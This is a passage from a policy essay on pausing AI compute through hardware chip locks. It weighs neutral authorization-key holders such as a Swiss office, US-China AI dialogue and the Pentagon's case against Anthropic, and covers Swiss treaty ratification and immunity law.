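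An American court case from 2026 shows how the Pentagon might argue about a neutral key holder. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

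If an American company's influence over its own software counts as a security risk, an office in Geneva that could stop the hardware surely would too. A Pentagon official could use the same reasoning to order only chips without locks.

The case is weaker evidence of what the government fears. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, so the government may have cared more about punishing a critic than about the company's influence over its models. A treaty on authorization keys would also differ from Anthropic's demands because the government would have agreed to it. But a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and opponents could quote the Pentagon's argument.

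Exempting the armed forces could still meet Buterin's target for cutting AI compute, but it would leave militaries with the only working AI data centers. Suppose the American and Chinese militaries each kept unlocked chips worth 2 percent of the world's AI compute, and every other AI chip had a lock. If the key holder refused to sign, the total would fall by 96 percent, well within the target. However, *d/acc* names militaries as the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Companies would also have a strong reason to move their most ambitious projects onto military chips.

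A narrower exemption would cover only the chips inside drones, ships and other weapons, and leave military data centers under the lock. This would fit the Oxford study's finding that detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political challenges, while rules for data centers look verifiable. Military data centers would still need foreign inspectors.

Another objection is that a pause would need military enforcement. A critic of Buterin's soft pause called it naive to expect such a cut in computing power without that enforcement, which the critic thought would clearly never happen. According to a report from the news site PANews, relayed by Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it was less difficult than other ideas for a pause, because the hardware would enforce it. Governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. To cheat, a country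 would have to manufacture new hardware, which would take months of preparation, whereas under other schemes it might only have to flip a few switches in secret.

His reply has merit, since nobody would need to send soldiers to a data center whose chips had already stopped, but it assumes that the locks hold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop before they could resist a capable state that feared getting caught. His reply also doesn't address what happens when somebody finds a secret factory making unlocked chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty provides for sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the project, while Plan A relies on destroying data centers. The ICRC would not carry out these threats, so somebody else would have to.

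### What Washington and Beijing are discussing now

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and a proposal for a dialogue on reducing AI risks followed. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control-style negotiations or discussion of export controls. They also want each side to send technical experts along with senior officials, because a 2024 meeting on AI stalled. That meeting took place in Geneva, so a neutral venue was evidently not enough to keep the talks going.

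In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) also argues for a modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". IFP, an American think tank, would go a little further and use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Preparing to verify an agreement would be a small but useful first step toward a chip lock.

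American skeptics expect any agreement to constrain the United States more than China. NIPP (2026), a national-security think tank in Virginia, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing its obligations, so regulation would probably put the United States at a disproportionate disadvantage. A chip lock would partly meet this objection, because a chip in Shenzhen would stop working without a signature, even if Chinese courts did not help. The lock would not help if Chinese factories made chips without it.

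China might not want a deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and doubts that a confident, rising power would accept such an invasive agreement over a gap of that size. Plan A's team replied that whichever country is falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. This makes timing difficult, because both countries have to want a pause at the same time, and which one wants it more changes with the gap.

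### Five arrangements

The table compares Plan A, which has no neutral, with four arrangements that include at least one. The United States and China also hold a key each in three of these arrangements (the single neutral, the group of neutrals, and the casting vote). In the fourth, a rule-bound neutral holds the only key.

| Arrangement | What each rival gains | What each rival risks | If the holder falls silent |
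|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral among three holders, with discretion (3-of-3) | A way to halt a race that neither will leave first | The neutral or the other rival stops the chips for a bad reason | Every covered chip stops within a week |
| A group of five neutrals sharing one of three keys | No single small state for the other side to capture | Slow decisions, or a group that splits into camps | Two silent members change nothing; three stop the chips |
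| One neutral in a rule-bound role | The other rival cannot stop the chips on a whim | The rules miss a real emergency, or lawyers fight over them | Every covered chip stops, unless a backup holder can sign |
| A neutral casting vote (2-of-3) | The other rival cannot stop the chips alone | The neutral sides with the other rival | The chips run if both rivals sign and stop if either refuses |
| No neutral, with each rival signing for the other's chips | No outsider has any power, and cheating brings quick retaliation | The other rival can cut off its economy at will | The chips that depend on the silent rival stop, and it can expect retaliation |

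A single neutral key holder with discretion would require the largest concession from both governments, because its refusal would matter only when both wanted to continue. They would be giving a small office the right to overrule them when they agreed. It is hard to imagine either government accepting that unless an AI disaster had already frightened it.

A group of neutrals would be easier to accept because the United States and China could both shape it. They might start with a list of nine countries and strike off two each, as parties to a commercial dispute sometimes do to choose arbitrators. The remaining five would each hold a share of one key, and any three could sign. Either power would have to win over three governments to force or prevent a signature. If each member independently had a 2 percent chance of failing in a given week, the group would miss about one weekly signature in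 13,000. The danger is that each rival would use its strikes to keep friendly countries on the list, and the group would end up as divided as the commission in Korea.

A neutral key holder bound by fixed rules suits rivals who will not let each other hold a key. Under a treaty, a six-month pause might begin after a joint notice from Washington and Beijing, or after a finding by certified laboratories in several countries. Neither government could then stop or restart the chips alone. Because everything would depend on one office, the treaty would need a backup holder who could sign in its place.

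The backup holder would have to know whether the office had refused to sign or had fallen silent. The chips cannot distinguish the two, because an owner could block any message ordering them to stop. The neutral could instead publish a signed refusal each time it meant to withhold authorization, and the backup would sign only if no refusal had appeared. But a great power might raid the office before it published the refusal, and the backup would then sign in good faith. It would be safer for the neutral to publish a single refusal at the start that covered the whole pause.

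A key holder with a casting vote affects the outcome even when it fails to vote. If the United States signs, China refuses and the Swiss office has lost power, the chips stop, as China wanted. The bigger obstacle is getting both powers to agree to a casting vote. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either would cede a tiebreaker to other nations, and argues that any procedure acceptable to one would tend to be unacceptable to the other. Each government would use a candidate's sanctions record and trade figures to try to predict its vote, and would reject the candidate if the prediction was unfavorable.

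Plan A's arrangement lacks the equal treatment that Buterin wanted, because each rival's messages keep only the other's chips running. A rival with a device-independent key is less frightening, because if China refused to sign, its own covered chips would stop in the same week as the American ones. That should discourage it from refusing lightly. The critic's worry about unequal dependence would remain.

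A compromise modeled on the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues might suit both governments better. Under that treaty, the head of the technical body can tighten certain limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A neutral's refusal could also expire. The chips would normally need all three signatures, but if the neutral had not signed after thirty days, they would accept the American and Chinese signatures alone.

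This would make the neutral's refusal a temporary warning. The rivals would have about four weeks to examine the evidence, and the pause would continue if either found it convincing and withheld its own signature. If both wanted to go on, the chips would restart. If the neutral stopped responding, the world would lose at most a month of computing. A great power would gain little by bullying the neutral, since its refusal would soon lapse anyway. The arrangement could not stop a race that both governments were determined to run, but a small neutral would be unlikely to hold out against both of them for a year or two under any arrangement.

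Thirty days without most AI compute would still be extremely expensive, so the United States and China might want to limit how often the neutral key holder could refuse to sign. They would also need to bar it from signing once and then immediately refusing again.

### What Switzerland would need at home

Switzerland's Federal Council can negotiate and sign a treaty on holding the keys, but both chambers of parliament would have to approve one this important. The treaty would almost certainly be open to a referendum, because Switzerland would need new federal law to carry it out. Such treaties normally go first to the cantons, parties and interest groups for at least three months of consultation. Once parliament approves the treaty, opponents have 100 days to collect the signatures needed to force a vote.

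In such a vote, a simple majority of voters decides. Joining an organization for collective security, however, requires an automatic referendum and a majority of both voters and cantons. Opponents could argue that a body with the power to shut down other countries' computers is such an organization. Parliament can also choose the stricter procedure for a treaty of exceptional importance, as it did for the European Economic Area in 1992, when 50.3 percent of voters said no.

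Swiss ratification takes time. The Federal Council decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and gave officials until the end of 2026 just to draft legislation for consultation. Swiss law lets the government apply an urgent treaty provisionally, as long as it sends the treaty to parliament within six months. Provisional application would be risky for an authorization key, because the Swiss office would lose its authority to sign if parliament or the voters later rejected the treaty.

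The legal basis for immunity depends on who holds the key. If the treaty created an international body in Geneva, the Federal Council could grant it immunity under the Host State Act, in force since 2008, without asking parliament for a special law. A Swiss government office would be more exposed, because a 1958 law makes the state pay for damage that its officials unlawfully cause in their work, even if nobody was at fault. Victims can claim only from the state, not from the officials. Parliament could deal with most such claims by declaring refusals under the treaty lawful.

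The office holding the keys could still be sued abroad. American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits in American courts, except over their commercial activities. A court might treat charging data centers a fee for each signature as commercial, so the treaty's members would do better to fund the office through fixed contributions. No form of immunity would protect its staff from sanctions.

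Switzerland's AI diplomacy is far from holding authorization keys. It plans to host a global AI summit in Geneva in 2027, after earlier ones in Britain, South Korea, France and India. These summits have produced voluntary declarations, and even those can be hard to agree on, as when the United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025. In 2024 the Swiss foreign ministry and the two federal technical universities also helped launch ICAIN, a network meant to give researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers.

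Geneva also hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that this forum is advancing, but that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Beijing might therefore want a key holder to answer to a body it helped found, and Washington would be unlikely to agree.
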